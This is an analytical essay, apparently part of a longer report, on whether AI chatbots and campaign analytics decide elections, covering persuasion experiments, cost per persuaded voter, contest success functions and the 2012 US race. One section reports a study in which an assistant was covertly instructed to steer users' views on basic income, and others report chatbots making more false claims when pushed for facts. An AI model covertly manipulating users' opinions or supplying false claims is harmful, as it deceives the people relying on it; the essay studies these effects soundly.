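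Personal information made the model little more persuasive, whether the researchers gave it a participant's own explanation of their view or trained it on nine demographic and political facts about each person. Earlier studies of personalised messages had similar results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts's 2024 test of political microtargeting with GPT-4 among several studies that found modest effects. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A detailed voter file would therefore make a campaign's chatbot little more persuasive, though it would still help the campaign decide whom to contact.

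The researchers think these chatbots are persuasive because of how much information they supply. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Techniques from psychology, such as framing a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

As the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When researchers instructed GPT-4o to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that must produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive, because a Llama model that the researchers told to invent information was no more effective. When the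 researchers chose every setting for persuasion, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

### From issues to candidates

Most people have weaker opinions about a particular policy than about who should be president. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections, in an article that Nature published on the same day. About two months before the 2024 election, the 2,306 American participants rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study.

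Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of video adverts researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In tests on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month.

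The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, as Scientific American reported in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Ordinary campaign contact also has larger effects when voters have no party label to go by. Chatbots' ability to persuade voters is still limited in a presidential race, even if they are more persuasive than ordinary campaign contact.

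None of these figures shows how many votes changed. Suppose a hundred Trump supporters each move from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means complete support for Harris. Their average rises by 4 points, but nobody changes their vote. The average would also rise by 4 points if four of them instead started at 0 and moved to 100 while the other 96 stayed where they were, but Harris would then gain four votes.

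The American result was closer to the first case. Science News reported that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, and quoted the political scientist Lisa Argyle's view that they change how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate. According to Rand's figures in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 American participants, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention. Participants stated these intentions just after a long conversation about the election, so the figures probably overstate the change in votes.

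### Stronger and weaker models

A campaign that uses a capable chatbot may well have an advantage over one that relies on people typing replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments that compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. A campaign's volunteers are unlikely to do better than champion debaters, at least in writing.

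If both campaigns have chatbots, the difference between models matters more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in all. It measured effects in percentage points of support for a policy, not points on an attitude scale. In the second experiment, from November 2025, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 per cent of participants to the chatbot's side, compared with 15.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 per cent for Grok 4. The ranking was the same on both issues, immigration and the minimum wage, so it probably reflects a real difference.

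Instructions made a larger difference than the choice of model. GPT-5 moved 20.4 per cent of people when it was simply told to persuade, but 11.0 per cent when it was told to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments. That gap of 9 points is wider than the 7 points between the best and worst models. The factual instruction helped Claude and Grok a little. A campaign could therefore lose the advantage of an excellent model by using a bad prompt, and it might not find out unless it ran an experiment.

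These four were all expensive commercial models. In a more direct comparison in 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned people to argue about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, with either Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Claude moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56, which makes Claude about 45 per cent more persuasive. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

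Models seem to have become more persuasive. In survey experiments from late 2024 and early 2025, older Claude models did no better than videos of people making the case. By August 2025, the average model raised support on immigration by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute this to the models' greater general ability. But the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation and had different instructions, and those changes may explain some of the improvement. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

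In conversation, a frontier model may be almost no more persuasive than a cheaper one if the weaker side tunes its model well, or perhaps 50% more persuasive at most. The larger advantage would be worth having if a campaign could get voters to talk to its model.

### Getting voters to talk

Campaigns' use of AI began with phone calls. Ahead of the 2024 elections, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley, from the start-up Civox. Swenson reported in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. The US Federal Communications Commission restricted AI-generated voice calls after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice.

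By 2026 text messages had become the more common route. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, less than 1 per cent, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won by a wide margin.

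The firm Vector Political had a similar experience. One of its partners told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 per cent (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). The partner also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, a figure that may include those who reply only once or ask the campaign to stop. Of those who respond, 10 to 20 per cent exchange ten texts or more.

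Voters already get more campaign texts than they want, and *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes people ignoring them. The start-up's founder believes that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI, but others may resent it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people to imagine that a campaigner or a campaign chatbot had contacted them, and reported that trying to persuade and using AI each counted against the campaign.

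Even so, more campaigns are using these tools. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, has a campaign chatbot although he told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). He saw it as another way to make people feel that his campaign was listening. For a campaign with few volunteers, answering every reply may matter more than how persuasive each answer is.

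### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what it costs to persuade people with a chatbot. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later. They then had to find out what it costs to start a chatbot conversation outside a survey.

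The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. Including 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of people are persuaded, that comes to about $74 per person persuaded. Offering people a dollar to take part reduced this to $53. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, reduced it to $48, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users. The researchers estimated that conventional video adverts cost $100 per person persuaded.

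This does not show that chatbots are cheaper, because the researchers assumed that video adverts have 1 per cent of their survey effect in real life but left the chatbot's effect at 100 per cent. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest that any of the 12 experts they consulted had suggested. At the experts' median of 14 per cent, the adverts would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

The cost breakdown is more reliable. Of the $3.68 that a conversation cost, 5 cents paid for the AI and the rest paid for attention. A campaign would save almost nothing by choosing a cheaper model, so it has little reason to accept a less persuasive one. If its rival reasons the same way, both will rent the most persuasive model available, and there will be no gap between them in what their AI can do.

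### From a conversation to votes

We can combine the steps between a laboratory effect and a vote using the example of a campaign that texts 1,000 people one month before an American presidential election.

| Step | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Have a conversation | 10 | 1 per cent, close to the Wisconsin and Vector Political figures |
| Change their voting intention | 0.4 | One in 25, from Rand's account of the American experiment. Assumed: the chatbot caused every change, and every change favours the campaign |
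| Still hold the new intention on election day | 0.13 | One-third. Assumed: intentions last as well as attitudes did |
| Vote | 0.13 | Assumed: everyone turns out |

The campaign persuades about one voter for every 7,500 people it texts. Most of the assumptions are generous, since people who answer a text between other tasks are probably less attentive than people in a paid study. But the assumed uptake, the share of people who have a full conversation, could be too low. If it were 10 per cent, the campaign would persuade about one voter for every 750 people texted. If uptake were 1 per cent but the election were more like Canada's or Poland's, with one person in ten changing their intention, it would persuade about one in 3,000.

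In this example, persuading one voter takes 75 conversations, about as many as Ellen Marsh's canvassers needed to gain one net vote. A chatbot could hold all 75 at once, so the hard part for the campaign is finding 75 people who want to talk.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a better model. Let N be the number of people approached, u the share who have a conversation, p the share of the effect that lasts, and e₁ and e₀ the effects of the stronger and weaker models. The stronger model gains an additional

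Nup(e₁ − e₀)

voters. Suppose that the stronger model changes 4 per cent of intentions and that the weaker one is less persuasive by the same proportion as DeepSeek was compared with Claude, which gives 2.75 per cent. If each side texts a million people, the stronger model persuades about 130 of them and the weaker one about 90. The capability gap is worth some 40 voters, which could decide only an extraordinarily close election. A campaign would gain more by raising uptake from 1 to 2 per cent with the weaker model than by switching to the stronger one.

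This calculation assumes that the two campaigns talk to different people, but in a real election the same undecided voter may hear from both. Lin and colleagues paired each participant with a chatbot that argued for one candidate, so their results do not show what happens when a second chatbot argues for the other. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside a laboratory meet many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them.

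A campaign might also respond by attacking the other side's chatbot instead of building its own. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT had three exchanges to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A campaign's own chatbot is openly partisan, especially in states such as California and North Dakota, where its first message must disclose that a virtual assistant is writing.

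### Assistants that people already use

People already talk to popular chatbots, so a company that runs one could try to persuade them by quietly changing its instructions. Velez and colleagues tested how well this could work. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other ordinary features, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

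Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the question of a $1,500 monthly payment, a net 21 per cent of people changed sides after the open conversation, compared with 1 per cent after the stealth treatment.

Part of the difference is that the assistant rarely raised basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had picked one with many openings and later added economic news and suggested questions to create more. But even among people who received at least one argument because of the treatment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one,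 and such brief mentions are probably much less persuasive than a full argument.

A small effect could still be important for a company with a very large audience. A shift of 1 per cent is 10 people per 1,000 users, whereas a campaign gains less than one voter from 1,000 texts. The 1 per cent estimate is for an obscure policy, not a presidential candidate, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 16 people per 1,000 to a gain of 37. If the effect is real, the advantage would come from owning the channel, so a rival campaign could not remove it by renting a better model.

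The company might lose that audience. People in the stealth group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the unmodified version did. They used it about as much as the other group during the experiment, but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it afterwards. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a scheme by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers had become more political.

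## How an edge in ability becomes a chance of winning

A small edge in ability decides who wins nearly every time in some kinds of contest but hardly ever in others. In an election, for example, a campaign chatbot that persuades 40 more voters than the rival campaign's will hardly ever change the winner. Economists describe this difference with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each rival's chance of winning from the rivals' strength or effort.

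### How strongly a contest rewards strength

The most common version, called the ratio form, is

p = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ).

Here p is the first rival's chance of winning, a is its strength, b is the other rival's strength, and r measures how strongly the contest rewards being stronger. Strength can be measured as effort, such as money, soldiers or hours of work, multiplied by how much each side gets out of it. A capability gap is a difference in that multiplier, since better tools let a side get more from the same effort.

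The odds on the first rival are (a/b)ʳ to one, so a large r magnifies a small edge.

| r | Chance of winning with a 10 per cent edge | Chance of winning with twice the rival's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | Almost 100% |

When r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding". The first name reflects that the stronger side wins more often than its share when r is above 1.

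The exponent r can also describe how much luck affects the outcome. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) reviews models in which each rival's performance is its effort combined with a random disturbance, and the better performance wins. If the disturbances are large, r is low, and as r approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery. As r grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, however small its lead.

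Estimating r from past contests is difficult because rivals choose their effort partly based on how well they expect to do. If a campaign spends most in the races it fears losing, its spending will appear to achieve little. Jia and colleagues list this problem, known as endogeneity, among the main difficulties in estimating contest functions.

An edge in one tool is also usually a much smaller edge in the whole contest. Suppose that AI conversations supply 1 per cent of a campaign's strength, and that its chatbot is 45 per cent more persuasive than its opponent's, the same edge Claude had over DeepSeek. The whole campaign is then less than half a per cent stronger. Even with r at 10, its chance of winning an otherwise equal contest rises only from 50 to 51 per cent.

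### Ratios and differences

In the ratio form, only the relative size of the two sides matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the absolute difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(b − a)]).

The constant k plays the same role as r, and exp means the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power in brackets. If k is 0.04, a side with a strength of 11 against 10 has a 51 per cent chance of winning. At 110 against 100 its chance is 60 per cent, and at 1,100 against 1,000 it is 98 per cent. The edge is 10 per cent each time, so the ratio form would give the same chance in all three cases. If the difference form is right, a constant percentage lead gives a higher chance of winning as both rivals grow stronger.

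Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground between well-informed armies whose weapons stay effective. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He said similar considerations apply to lawsuits and political campaigns. But the choice also depends partly on the units used to measure strength, since, as Jia and colleagues point out, taking logarithms of strength turns one form into the other. A claim that one AI model is 10 per cent better than another therefore means little until somebody specifies the scale and shows how a lead on it affects the chance of winning.

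The two forms also give different results for a rival that makes no effort. It is certain to lose in the ratio form if its opponent spends anything, but it keeps some chance in the difference form, so giving up can be sensible. Hirshleifer worked through an example of the difference form with k at 0.04, in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side does best by spending about 66, and the second by spending nothing, which leaves it a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. Matching its opponent's spending would raise that to 50 per cent, but the improvement is worth only about 43 to the second side and would cost about 66.

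In this example, both sides have equally good tools, but one wins 93 per cent of the time because it wants the prize more. An observer who saw only the result might well attribute it to greater skill.

### The paradox of power

The poorer side in a conflict often has more to gain from fighting, so it may put in a large enough share of its resources to do as well as the richer side. Economists call this the paradox of power.

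Suppose two neighbours have resources of 120 and 80. Each divides its resources between producing goods and fighting, and the fighting determines how they share everything they produce. Here p is a share of the goods, not a chance of winning them all. If r is 1, each side does best by spending 50 on fighting, given what the other spends. The richer side then produces 70 and the poorer side 30, and each takes half of the total, even though the richer side started with 50 per cent more resources.

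The poorer side devotes 62.5 per cent of its resources to fighting, compared with 42 per cent for the richer side. It gives up little production by fighting, and most of the goods it hopes to take belong to its neighbour. Economists have found support for this pattern in laboratory experiments.

In this example, the two sides do equally well as long as r is no more than 4. Above that, the poorer side runs out of resources. When r is 10, it puts all 80 of its units into fighting, while the richer side puts in about 88 and takes 72 per cent of the 32 units of goods that remain. Both sides end up with less than they had when r was 1.

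A rival with worse tools may therefore make up for them with effort, if the contest is not too decisive and the rival has effort to spare. So it is risky to infer from an even result that there was no capability gap.

### An election as margin plus chance

For an election, it is easier to work with percentage points of the vote than with an abstract measure of strength. If m is a candidate's expected lead over the opponent, d is the change in that lead from having better tools than the opponent, and s is the uncertainty, the chance of winning is

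P(win) = Φ((m + d)/s).

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the difference between the expected and actual leads, including the effects of polling errors and late events. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. The formula has what Jia and colleagues call the probit form, in which the outcome is the difference between the two sides' efforts plus normally distributed noise.

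The table shows what tools that improve a candidate's lead by half a point are worth.

| Expected lead without the tools | Chance of winning, s = 3 points | Chance of winning, s = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | From 50% to 57% | From 50% to 84% |
| −1 point | From 37% to 43% | From 2% to 16% |
| −4 points | From 9% to 12% | Stays near 0% |

In a tied race with an uncertainty of 3 points, the tools raise the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points. If they never hurt the candidate, they change the winner in about 7 of every 100 such elections. In the other 93, the result would have been the same without them, even if they gained the candidate some votes.

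Less uncertainty makes the tools more valuable in a tied race, but nearly worthless to a candidate who is 4 points behind. Luck might bring that candidate close enough for half a point to matter if the uncertainty is 3 points, but there is almost no chance of that if it is 0.5 points.

The same formula converts earlier estimates of votes gained into chances of winning. In the simulated Senate race, the richer campaign gained 15,197 net votes from testing, or 0.3 points if 5 million people voted. Against an opponent that tested nothing, that gain would raise its chance in a tied race from 50 to 54 per cent when s is 3. The 40 extra voters from a more persuasive chatbot would change the margin by at most 80 votes, which would decide about one tied race in 5,000 in the same state.

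### Two contests that leave little to chance

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and very small differences in speed decide who makes a profit. When the price of a share moves on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on other exchanges for an instant. Some firms race to take these offers, while the firms that posted them race to cancel. Each exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins and the others get nothing, even if they reacted to the same news with the same technology.

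Ordinary trading records leave out failed orders, so they do not show who lost these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) instead uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including those that failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second.

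Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They also accounted for most of the losses, because they were usually racing one another. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of the races and was the first loser in 18 per cent, while the second won 18 per cent and was the first loser in 27 per cent. A large speed advantage over an ordinary investor is therefore very valuable, but the fastest firms are so evenly matched that each often loses. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

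A very different pattern appears in a law of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. It describes a battle in which every soldier can aim at any enemy. Let x and y be the numbers on each side, and u and v the effectiveness of each soldier, meaning how many enemies one soldier can put out of action in a given time. The first side loses soldiers at the rate vy and the second at the rate ux. The two sides are evenly matched when

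ux² = vy².

Because this equation squares numbers but not effectiveness, an army half the size of its opponent needs soldiers four times as effective to match it. It has half as many people shooting, and each of them attracts twice as much fire, so better weapons have to make up for both. An army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective. When weapons are equal, an army of 1,000 destroys an army of 500 and has about 866 soldiers left.

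If soldiers fire at an area without aiming at individuals, a force's strength no longer depends on the square of its numbers. A larger force in the same area presents more targets, which cancels the benefit of its extra guns. Doubling effectiveness then makes up for having half the numbers. Lanchester gave an example in which switching from area fire to aimed fire reverses the result, even though neither side changes its weapons. A hundred machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at areas, the machine-gunners win and lose about 75 of their number. But if the riflemen can get close enough to aim at individuals, they win even after losing half their force on the way. Their strength is then 600², or 360,000, compared with 16 × 100², or 160,000, for the machine-gunners.

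Real battles fall between these extremes, and some military modellers use an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2. An army with half the numbers would then need to be about 2.8 times as effective. The equations leave out morale, surprise and luck. Hirshleifer notes that the equations make the stronger side certain to win, as the ratio form does in the limit as r becomes infinite.

Chance plays little part in either Lanchester's battles or the trading races, but numbers count as strength only in the battles. An army can make up for poor rifles by bringing more of them, whereas a trading firm cannot make up for being slow by sending more slow messages.

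In some contests, quality hardly matters until it crosses a threshold. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models one swarm of armed drones attacking another. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm became as effective as a swarm 10 to 100 times its size. That value probably depends on how far the attackers keep from the defenders. The result comes from one simulated scenario, but it shows why a small improvement could be useless to one side and decisive for another that was just short of the threshold.

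### What to ask of an AI contest

To predict whether the better AI will win a contest, it helps to know how much of the result is chance. An AI system that reacts to market news a few microseconds sooner than its rival could win nearly every race to trade on it. The same system might give a political campaign an advantage that a single bad week would wipe out. General measures of ability do not distinguish the two cases, because they do not measure how much chance affects each contest.

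The value of an edge also depends on whether second place gets anything. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) contrasts winner-take-all contests with ones that divide the prize in proportion to each side's investment, and suggests that the proportional kind suits market competition and spending on cybersecurity. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 million a year, and one is 10 per cent stronger. If they share the market in proportion to strength, the leader earns about $52 million and its rival earns $48 million, which it can spend on catching up. If customers all choose the better product, the leader earns $100 million.

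A contest may also have no winner, because even the stronger side may not be good enough to win. One version of the contest success function in Jia and colleagues' review allows for this by adding a constant to the denominator. They mention patent races as an application. With strengths of 1.1 and 1 and a constant of 1, the stronger side wins 35 per cent of the time, the weaker side wins 32 per cent of the time, and otherwise nobody wins.

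Finally, repetition can make a tiny edge reliable. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was "right 50.75 percent of the time" and that this was enough to make billions. That accuracy is barely better than a coin toss on one trade, but over 10,000 independent trades it gives a firm about a 93 per cent chance of being right more often than wrong. Small prizes can also add up. The average London trading race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

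Elections happen far too rarely for a small edge to add up to a reliable advantage. Tools that raise a party's chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent would give it about one extra presidential victory every 60 years, assuming that every race would otherwise be tied and the other party never caught up. If each victory strengthens the winner for the next round, the rounds are no longer independent, and winning the early ones becomes more valuable. In a contest that happens only once, a side with a 57 per cent chance of winning still has a 43 per cent chance of losing, with no later round in which to use its better tools.

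## Whether better tools decided the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2026

Commentators credited better tools with Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. In 2026 the Republicans used AI more than the Democrats did, but lost both houses of Congress. A useful way to test such explanations is to work out how large an effect would have changed the result, and then ask whether the tools could have had an effect that large.

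Results in particular states decide American presidential elections, because nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes. In 2012 Mitt Romney could have won Florida, Ohio and Virginia, the three closest states that Obama carried, and still lost, 272 to 266. He also needed Colorado, where Obama led by 5.4 points. In 2016 Hillary Clinton would have won by carrying Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, but she needed all three. Trump's widest lead in those states was 0.8 points, in Wisconsin.

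| Election | Lead to overcome | Winner's voters who would have had to switch, per 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| President, 2012 | 5.4 points in Colorado | 27 |
| President, 2016 | 0.8 points in Wisconsin, and less in Michigan and Pennsylvania | 4 |
| House of Representatives, 2026 | 14.1 points nationally | 71 |

A voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so the number of switchers needed to erase a lead is half its size. A tool that brings out new supporters has to bring out twice as many people. The House has no single deciding state, so the last row gives only a rough idea of the task the Republicans faced.

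### 2012: Obama's analysts and Romney's Orca

Obama's campaign had the better tools in 2012, and people on both sides said so. OR/MS Today's *Analytics* (2013), an article in a magazine for operations researchers, makes the strongest case that they mattered. It draws on Andrew Drechsler, whose firm had done Obama's microtargeting in 2008, and Alex Lundry, a senior strategist for Romney. Drechsler said that building a model normally took about two weeks in 2008, but could take as little as 24 hours in 2012. Analysts could also try 18,000 or 19,000 combinations of factors, up from about 1,000 in 2008.

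Lundry agreed that the Democrats had an enormous advantage, but he attributed it to time rather than better software or data, since the Republicans had many of the same resources. Obama had no serious rival for his party's nomination and could spend two years preparing for the general election, while Romney had about six months after winning a contested primary. If Lundry is right, some of the advantage people credit to analytics came from Obama being the sitting president.

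Both men worked for firms that sold microtargeting, and they tended to illustrate its power with races their side had won. Drechsler pointed to Heidi Heitkamp, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in North Dakota even though the forecaster Nate Silver had given the Republicans a 92 per cent chance. Such forecasts should be wrong about one time in twelve, and a list of upsets leaves out the well-targeted candidates who lost.

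Romney's best-known failure was Orca, a program for getting out the vote on election day. Volunteers at polling places were supposed to report who had voted, so the campaign could contact supporters who hadn't. According to OR/MS Today, the campaign apparently never tested the system at full scale, and the volume of messages that day crashed its servers. The article suggests Orca might well have made a difference if it had worked.

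To win Romney the election, a working Orca would have had to increase his vote in Colorado by nearly 12 per cent in a single day, and also win him Florida, Ohio and Virginia. Obama won Colorado by about 138,000 votes, and Romney received about 1.19 million there. Florida by itself would have been easier to win, because Obama's lead of about 74,000 there was less than 2 per cent of Romney's vote.

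An experiment that Obama's campaign ran in February 2012 provides better evidence for the power of its tools. Pacific Standard reports that volunteers made about 300,000 calls to a random sample of registered voters, and two days later the campaign polled about 20,000 people from the treatment and control groups. Those in the treatment group were about 4 points more likely to support Obama, an effect that David Nickerson, the campaign's director of experiments, called "stunning".

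If a 4-point gain had lasted until November and applied to everyone in Colorado, it would have been larger than the 2.7 points of vote share that Romney needed to take from Obama. But the campaign measured the gain two days after the calls and nine months before the election, and early persuasion effects have usually disappeared when researchers have measured them again. The campaign made the calls to build a model of which voters were persuadable, and didn't expect the calls themselves to win lasting votes. Elan Kriegel, who ran analytics for the contested states, found that the people who seemed persuadable in March were different from those who seemed persuadable in the autumn, so even the model was useful for only a limited time. A similar experiment in Wisconsin in 2008 had made voters less likely to support the candidate.

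The campaign's tests also gave little support to the idea that it won by telling each kind of voter something different. Jeremy Bird, its national field director, said that a broad economic message beat the targeted scripts in almost every test he saw. Amelia Showalter, who ran digital analytics, found that the best fundraising email was usually the best for everyone. In separate experiments, the political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner showed people mail from an invented candidate who promised to fight either for the middle class or for a narrower group, such as Latinos or union members. The narrower groups typically didn't respond better to the promises aimed at them, and people outside a group sometimes liked the candidate less after seeing mail aimed at it. Commercial models of the time identified only 73 per cent of Hispanic voters and 68 per cent of Black voters correctly,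 so targeted mail risked reaching the wrong people.

The campaign did not test some other parts of its operation. It asked supporters on Facebook to contact particular friends it wanted to reach, and more than 600,000 people made over five million contacts. Showalter told Pacific Standard that she had no idea whether this had produced 100 extra votes or 100,000. Extrapolating from a 2010 Facebook study gives about 20,000 votes nationwide, compared with Obama's national lead of five million. The campaign ran very few experiments on television advertising, its largest expense. It surveyed about 10,000 voters a night and watched for changes where its adverts were running, but such changes could have had other causes.

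The benefit of testing was clearest in fundraising, where a campaign can count the money. Showalter's team found that people who had never donated would often give $10 if an email asked them for $3 and the web page offered $10 as its smallest standard amount. Odd sums such as $59 brought in more than round ones. However, Obama's campaign raised nearly $1.1 billion in all, so another few million dollars probably helped him less than it would have helped a poorer candidate.

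Researchers have tried to estimate the effect of Obama's local operation as a whole by studying field offices, where staff organise volunteers. The offices are not a form of analytics, but volunteers use the campaign's lists there. Darr and Levendusky (2014), in *Relying on the Ground Game*, estimated that a Democratic field office raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 1 percentage point. Masket, Sides and Vavreck (2016), in *The Ground Game in the 2012 Presidential Election*, found that Obama's offices had smaller effects in 2012, about 0.3 points in counties with one office and 0.6 points in counties with two or more. They concluded that the offices might have won him Florida, but not the election.

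Even the larger estimate is much smaller than the gap Romney needed to close in Colorado. If every Colorado county had a field office and each gained Obama 1 point of vote share at Romney's expense, the offices would account for 2 points of his 5.4-point lead. The true effect would be smaller if Obama's staff put offices in places where his support would have held up anyway.

Enos and Fowler's study of turnout leaves more room for a decisive effect. They compared people who lived in the same television market but on opposite sides of a state border. Both groups saw much the same adverts, but only one received intensive local campaigning. They estimated that the two presidential campaigns together raised turnout in heavily contested states by 7 to 8 percentage points in 2012, mostly through local campaigning. About 3.7 million people in Colorado were eligible to vote, so a typical effect there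 would mean roughly 275,000 extra voters. They would account for Obama's whole lead in the state only if about three in four of them voted for him.

A split that uneven is unlikely, because Romney's campaign was also working hard to turn out its supporters. It would also describe the effect of having local campaigns at all, most of which would have existed without sophisticated models. Dan Porter, who directed Obama's statistical modelling, pointed out that people judge a baseball pitcher against the average professional who might otherwise have the job. By that standard, Obama's campaign should be compared with a version of itself that still had plenty of money, adverts and volunteers but used them with less analytical skill.

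Pacific Standard asked four of the campaign's senior staff how much of Obama's national lead of about 4 points was due to the campaign's work. Three wouldn't give a number. The fourth, Kriegel, said "two points", and later added "at most". If Obama's lead had been 2 points smaller in every state, he would have lost only Florida, since he won Ohio, his next-closest state, by 3. The campaign concentrated on contested states, so its effect there may have been larger than the national average. But to decide the election, the campaign's work would have had to add more than 5 points to his lead in Colorado, and analytics was only part of that work.

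The political scientist Allan Lichtman went further and argued, based on a model of 13 factors that mostly describe the country's circumstances and the governing party's record, that campaigning has little influence on the presidential popular vote. He accepted that this might not apply to close contests in a few states, which is where analytics would matter most. The same model also wrongly predicted a victory for Kamala Harris in 2024. The comparison with Colorado is better evidence because it allows for a real effect and still shows that the effect was too small to decide the election.

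### 2016: Clinton's models and Trump's adverts

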